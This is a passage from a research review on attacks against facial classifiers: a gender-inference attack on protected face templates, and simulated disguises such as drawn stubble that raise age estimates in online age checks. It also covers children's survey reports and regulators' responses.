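2. Compare the intercepted template with all of them, using the matcher's own similarity score.
3. Average the ten highest scores among the men and the ten highest among the women, and choose the gender with the higher average.

The paper tested two protection methods. PFRNet trains a network to separate gender from identity, while PE-MIU cuts the template into blocks and shuffles them. In a standard plot of the templates, men and women no longer formed separate clusters, so both methods looked safe. Ordinary classifiers trained on PE-MIU templates identified gender correctly only 50% to 71% of the time. On PFRNet templates, their accuracy ranged from 51% to 86%, so that method already revealed gender on some datasets.

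The attack identified gender correctly for an average of 79.5% of PFRNet templates and 88.7% of PE-MIU templates. The attacker and the target always used different datasets. The single most similar face had the right gender for 75% of PFRNet templates and 85% of PE-MIU templates. For PE-MIU, a majority vote among the 11 most similar faces raised this only to about 87%. If the 11 votes had been independent, the majority would have been right more than 99% of the time. So the errors seem to come from particular people whose templates resemble those of the other gender, and comparing them with more faces doesn't help much.

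Testing the attack on altered photographs would require running PrivacyNet or a similar tool on labelled faces and repeating the three steps with an ordinary matcher.

*Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks* (2025) found that newer ways of protecting templates also leak. Compression, added noise and transformation each left a substantial amount of demographic information in the templates. Only encryption stopped the leak. One system combined compression and a transformation with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer compare two templates without decrypting either. It reduced attribute classifiers to chance with little loss of matching accuracy. A portrait on a social network can't be protected this way, because its owner wants other people to see it.

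## Age checks: simulated disguises and reports from users

The clearest practical effect of fooling a demographic classifier is in age checks, where too high an estimate lets a child in. Laws in several countries now lead services to run these checks.

In the United Kingdom, services that allow pornography and other highly harmful material must use "highly effective" age checks to keep out under-18s. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, counted over 69 million completed checks on 32 services between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months (*Report on the use of age assurance*, 2026). Of these services, 91% offered facial age estimation, more than any other method. The UK government also plans to bar under-16s from some social media services starting in spring 2027. Since December 2025, Australia has required platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s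 from holding accounts, and some platforms estimate age from a selfie or video. When Guest and colleagues reviewed EU law in 2025, it encouraged age checks but did not require facial estimation.

### Error margins and age buffers

*Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) gives a mean error of 3.08 years from tests by NIST, the US standards institute. Services can allow for errors of that size with a buffer, which Ofcom calls a challenge age. Under "Challenge 25", a person passes as an adult only if the estimate is at least 25, and anyone with a lower estimate has to prove their age in another way.

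Athar, Koner and colleagues (2026), in *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems*, measured what a buffer does. They built an age estimator to help staff of India's national identity system find false birth dates, and tested it on 283,515 photographs. Its mean error was 2.94 years. When an estimate fell within a set margin of 18, on either side, the system left the decision to a document check:

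| Margin around 18 | Under-18s taken for adults | Adults taken for under-18s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67% | 2.35% |
| 1.8 years | 2.15% | 0.78% |
| 2.9 years | 1% | 0.38% |

An online service should expect higher rates than these. They cover everyone under 18, including toddlers, whom no model would classify as adults, so the rate for 16- and 17-year-olds alone must be higher. Athar and colleagues also chose the 2.9-year margin using the test photographs.

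### Live cameras and uploaded files

Adversarial perturbations are poorly suited to age checks that use a live camera. A user who uploads a photograph controls every pixel value and can submit a perturbed file. With a live camera, the pixel values depend on the face, the light and the sensor, and they change from frame to frame. A user could hold a perturbed picture up to the camera, but photographing it again would distort the perturbation, and many services check for this kind of substitution.

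This protection is weaker on computers than on phones. *The Folly of AI for Age Verification* (McIlroy-Young, 2025) points out that modern phone cameras have a cryptographic check that the images came from the camera, while ordinary webcams don't. Someone who could replace the camera's images would still need a perturbation that transfers to a commercial model they can't inspect.

Changing the face itself avoids all of these obstacles.

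### Drawn stubble on seven models

Sarridis and colleagues tested this in July 2026 by simulating disguises that a child could draw with a marker or ordinary cosmetics. Software located points on each face and drew either beard stubble, a moustache, eye make-up or lipstick onto the photograph, leaving the rest of the picture unchanged.

The photographs of children came from UTKFace (ages 6–12), Adience (age groups 4–6 and 8–13) and FairFace (ages 3–9). Three of the seven models, the FairFace network, MiVOLO and ViT-Age, are image models trained to predict age. Two others, SigLIP2 and MetaCLIP2, were first trained on captioned pictures, and an outside developer then retrained them to predict age groups. The remaining two, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.6, are general vision-language models.

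The table gives flip rates, the share of correctly rejected children whom the model then accepted as 13 or older:

| Model | Stubble, UTKFace | Stubble, Adience | Stubble, FairFace | Lipstick, UTKFace | Lipstick, Adience | Lipstick, FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 19.0% | 30.3% | 7.6% | 6.9% | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| MiVOLO | 61.0% | 42.5% | 61.4% | 13.2% | 7.5% | 11.9% |
| ViT-Age | 37.3% | 10.1% | 22.5% | 6.5% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
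| SigLIP2 | 21.0% | 16.2% | 11.3% | 39.5% | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| MetaCLIP2 | 23.6% | 14.4% | 16.0% | 17.7% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 16.5% | 7.4% | 9.3% | 10.7% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7.3% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Stubble had a higher flip rate than lipstick on every dataset for six of the seven models. The exception was SigLIP2, which lipstick fooled more often. MiVOLO correctly rejected 77.3% of the FairFace children before the change and 29.8% with stubble, so it would have let in seven out of ten children aged 3–9. (The rates for Adience are slightly unfair to the models, since its 8–13 group includes some children who really are 13.)

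A model's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not predict how well it resisted disguises. ViT-Age and LLaVA-1.6 had almost the same mean error, 3.3 and 3.2 years, but on UTKFace, adding stubble made ViT-Age accept 37.3% of the faces it had correctly rejected, compared with 7.3% for LLaVA. An operator who chooses an age estimator by its mean error could therefore pick one that is more easily fooled by a drawn beard.

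LLaVA may have done better partly because it placed most children well below 13 in the unaltered pictures. On UTKFace, stubble raised its age estimates by an average of 1.5 years and the FairFace network's by 1.8, yet the FairFace network's decisions flipped more than twice as often. The FairFace network had also accepted 16.3% of the children in the unaltered pictures, compared with 2.0% for LLaVA, so it probably had many more estimates just under the cutoff.

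### Why the moustache barely worked

Averaged over all models and datasets, the four changes had very different effects. Sarridis and colleagues also had an image generator, Stable Diffusion 2, paint more realistic versions of each:

| Change | Flip rate, drawn | Fall in correct rejections, drawn (percentage points) | Shift in estimated age, drawn | Flip rate, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubble or beard | 20.8% | 16.8 | +2.9 years | 36.3% |
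| Lipstick | 9.9% | 7.2 | +1.6 years | 8.8% |
| Eye make-up | 4.8% | 1.1 | −0.2 years | 9.8% |
| Moustache | 2.5% | 0.1 | +0.1 years | 15.7% |

The flip rate counts only children who went from rejected to accepted because their estimated age rose above the threshold. With the drawn moustache, about as many children went from accepted to rejected, so its 2.5% flip rate is mostly the jitter that any change to a picture would cause in estimates close to 13. MiVOLO correctly rejected more children with the moustache than without it. With stubble, correct rejections fell by nearly as much as the flip rate implies, so its effect is real.

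The generated moustache worked much better than the drawn one, and the generated beard raised estimates by 6.5 years. But the generator also repaints the skin around the beard and may make the whole face look older. The drawn versions are a closer guide to what a child could do, because a child can't draw a photorealistic beard with a pencil.

### What visible changes add

Like adversarial perturbations, drawn stubble can change a model's age estimates, but it requires no gradients, source model or computation. It moved MiVOLO's estimates by an average of 6.8 to 8.6 years, depending on the dataset, well above the four-year shift that *From Pixels to Trajectory* counted as a successful gradient attack.

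It also raised every model's average estimate on every dataset, though sometimes by less than a year. Sarridis and colleagues explain that facial hair goes with adulthood in the training photographs, so models learn to treat it as strong evidence of age. Ilyas and colleagues would call facial hair a robust feature, as opposed to a faint pattern that only networks pick up. Compression and the other kinds of purification would leave it in place because they are meant to preserve what people can see.

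Anyone looking at the picture can see the change, but this matters little when no person reviews it. A human moderator would presumably not mistake a six-year-old with drawn stubble for a teenager, but Sarridis and colleagues did not ask people to judge the altered faces.

The researchers acknowledge that simulated disguises are not a substitute for photographs of people wearing real ones. Real make-up smudges, catches the light and moves with the face, which could make it more or less effective than an overlay. No one appears to have published a controlled test of age estimates on children wearing real make-up, or of any of these disguises on a commercial age check. The two vision-language models date from 2024 and 2025, and no one seems to have repeated the test on current ones.

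### Differences between groups

On FairFace photographs, averaged over the seven models, stubble flipped the age classification of 24.0% of Indian children, 23.7% of Black children, 19.2% of Middle Eastern children, 17.9% of Latino children and 17.7% of White children. The rates were lowest for Southeast Asian (15.2%) and East Asian (13.9%) children. Girls had higher rates than boys for all four changes. The gap was clearest for eye make-up (4.8% for girls and 2.4% for boys) and lipstick (10.2% and 7.8%), and negligible for the moustache (2.0% and 1.9%).

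MiVOLO accounts for almost half of the average flip rate for stubble on this dataset, so the differences between racial groups may largely reflect how that one model treats them. They may also come mostly from errors that exist before stubble is added. If a model already overestimates ages in one group, more of that group's children have estimated ages just below 13, and the same increase takes more of them past it. Comparing how many years stubble adds to the estimates for each group would show whether stubble itself affects the groups differently.

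### Training against the disguises

Sarridis and colleagues then tried to make the models more robust. They left each model's internal features unchanged and trained a small classifier on top of them to separate underage from older faces. The training set included underage faces with the four drawn changes, equal in number to 1%, 5% or 10% of the underage photographs.

The researchers compared ordinary training with four methods for reducing a model's reliance on misleading cues. BPA, which sorts the training photographs into clusters with similar features and adjusts how much each cluster counts, was the most reliable. With 1% of photographs altered, the MiVOLO-based classifier correctly rejected 59.2% of children under the most damaging change after ordinary training, and 93.0% after training with BPA. The flip rate for stubble fell from about 34% to 3.7%. BPA was the best method for all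 seven models at this level, but not always at 5% or 10%.

These results look better than they are. Only the underage training photographs had anything drawn on them, so a classifier could improve its score by learning that a drawn mark means "child". That would work on these four overlays but might fail on real cosmetics or a fifth disguise, which the test didn't include. The test set for this part also contained only children, so a classifier that rejected everybody would have scored 100%. The published scores don't show how many older users the new classifiers would turn away.

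### What children report

The main evidence from real age checks is what children and parents say about them. For *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026), Nansen, Sandberg and colleagues held five focus groups with 15 Australians aged 12 to 16 between December 2025 and February 2026, just after the country's restrictions began. They recruited the participants through school newsletters, met them in groups of two to four for up to an hour, and sorted the transcripts into themes.

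Participants said that they or people they knew had used make-up, costumes, lighting and facial expressions to look older in a face check. Some of the disguises would have looked absurd to a person. Nansen and colleagues quote four accounts of altered appearance. Only one came from a child describing his own check, and he had changed his lighting and expression but hadn't used make-up. The other three were about friends or people online. Participants also described simpler methods, such as giving a false birth date or having an older relative take the check. Several had never faced a check. Two girls chose not to try the face check, one because she wasn't sure her parents would allow it and the other because she thought she wouldn't look old enough.

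Reports like these can't establish a success rate, because nobody counted the attempts and people are probably more likely to describe tricks that worked. Nansen and colleagues add that peer pressure can shape what children say in a group, and that their participants were all urban and middle-class. Some participants also got banned accounts back within days without doing anything special, so when a child regained access after using a disguise, weak enforcement may have been the reason.

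The stories also don't show what would have happened without the disguise. Suppose a model's age estimates follow a bell curve centred on the true age and are off by 3.08 years on average. About 40% of 15-year-olds would pass a cutoff of 16 without a disguise. If a disguise added 2.9 years, the average for drawn stubble, about 69% would pass, so more than half of the children who credited the disguise would have got in anyway.

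The best-known story from the UK has the same problem. In research by the charity Internet Matters, reported by Euronews (2026), a mother said that a 12-year-old boy drew on a moustache and passed a check that estimated his age as 15. An overestimate of three years is common for this kind of software, and a drawn moustache was the least effective change in the experiment by Sarridis and colleagues. The moustache may have helped him pass, but we can't tell from this account.

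Euronews also reports that a third of the 1,270 children in the charity's survey had bypassed an age check in the previous two months, some of them with drawn moustaches. However, the charity confirmed that the moustaches came up only in its focus groups, not in the survey, according to *Response to Internet Matters report* by AVPA, the trade body for companies that sell age checks. In the survey, the most common method was giving a false date of birth, which 13% of children had done.

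*Children's circumvention behaviours online* (BMG Research, 2026), a larger survey commissioned by the UK government, gives some idea of how common disguises are. It surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 in May 2026. Of these children, 26% had encountered facial age estimation, and 39% said they had got around some kind of age check. Some 24% had posed as someone older, and 6% of that group mentioned altered images or disguises. That is about 1.4% of all the children, and it combines edited files with make-up and costumes. The figure is based on what children said they had done, which some may not have wanted to admit, and it does not show how often these methods work.

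### Replies from providers and regulators

AVPA argues that disguises succeed only where a service has set up its check badly. It recommends liveness detection, limits on repeated attempts, new checks on existing accounts and monitoring of users' behaviour.

Liveness detection tests whether a real person is in front of the camera, so it should stop the photographs, videos and game characters that children also described using. But liveness detection in this narrow sense would not catch a child with drawn stubble, who is a real person. AVPA says that credible systems should not be fooled by a drawn moustache and that those that are would fail certification, but it gives no test results. Stopping make-up would require a detector that recognises the make-up itself. *Generalized Disguise Makeup Presentation Attack Detection Using an Attention-Guided Patch-Based Framework* (2026) develops one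 for face recognition, using pictures of real disguises from the web, and describes the problem as underexplored. It does not measure how the disguises affect age estimates.

Limits on repeated attempts are more clearly useful, since each extra try gives a disguise another chance to work.

An age buffer makes any disguise less effective, because the disguise has to raise the estimate further. If MiVOLO correctly estimates a 12-year-old's age without a disguise, its average shift for stubble would raise the estimate to between 19 and 21. That passes a cutoff of 18 but fails Challenge 25. If stubble has the same effect at 17, a 17-year-old's estimate would rise to between 24 and 26, close to the Challenge 25 threshold. Buffers are harder to use with lower age limits. Adding seven years to a limit of 13 would send most teenagers to a document check, and many 13-year-olds have no suitable document.

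Ofcom expects services to use both liveness detection and a challenge age where relevant, but found that some used only one or neither. It says circumvention appears to be low, but warns that children may under-report it. However, its figures show that around one in ten 15- to 17-year-olds spent time in December 2025 on dating services that had age checks to keep them out. The figure doesn't show how they got in. After Ofcom intervened, dating services began adding measures such as challenge ages and liveness detection.

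Sarridis and colleagues recommend using a face-based age estimate only as part of a broader check. They note that other signals, such as account activity, might catch a child whom the face model lets through, but nobody has tested this. Ofcom has "serious doubts" about some systems that infer age from activity, and says they may have missed large numbers of children.
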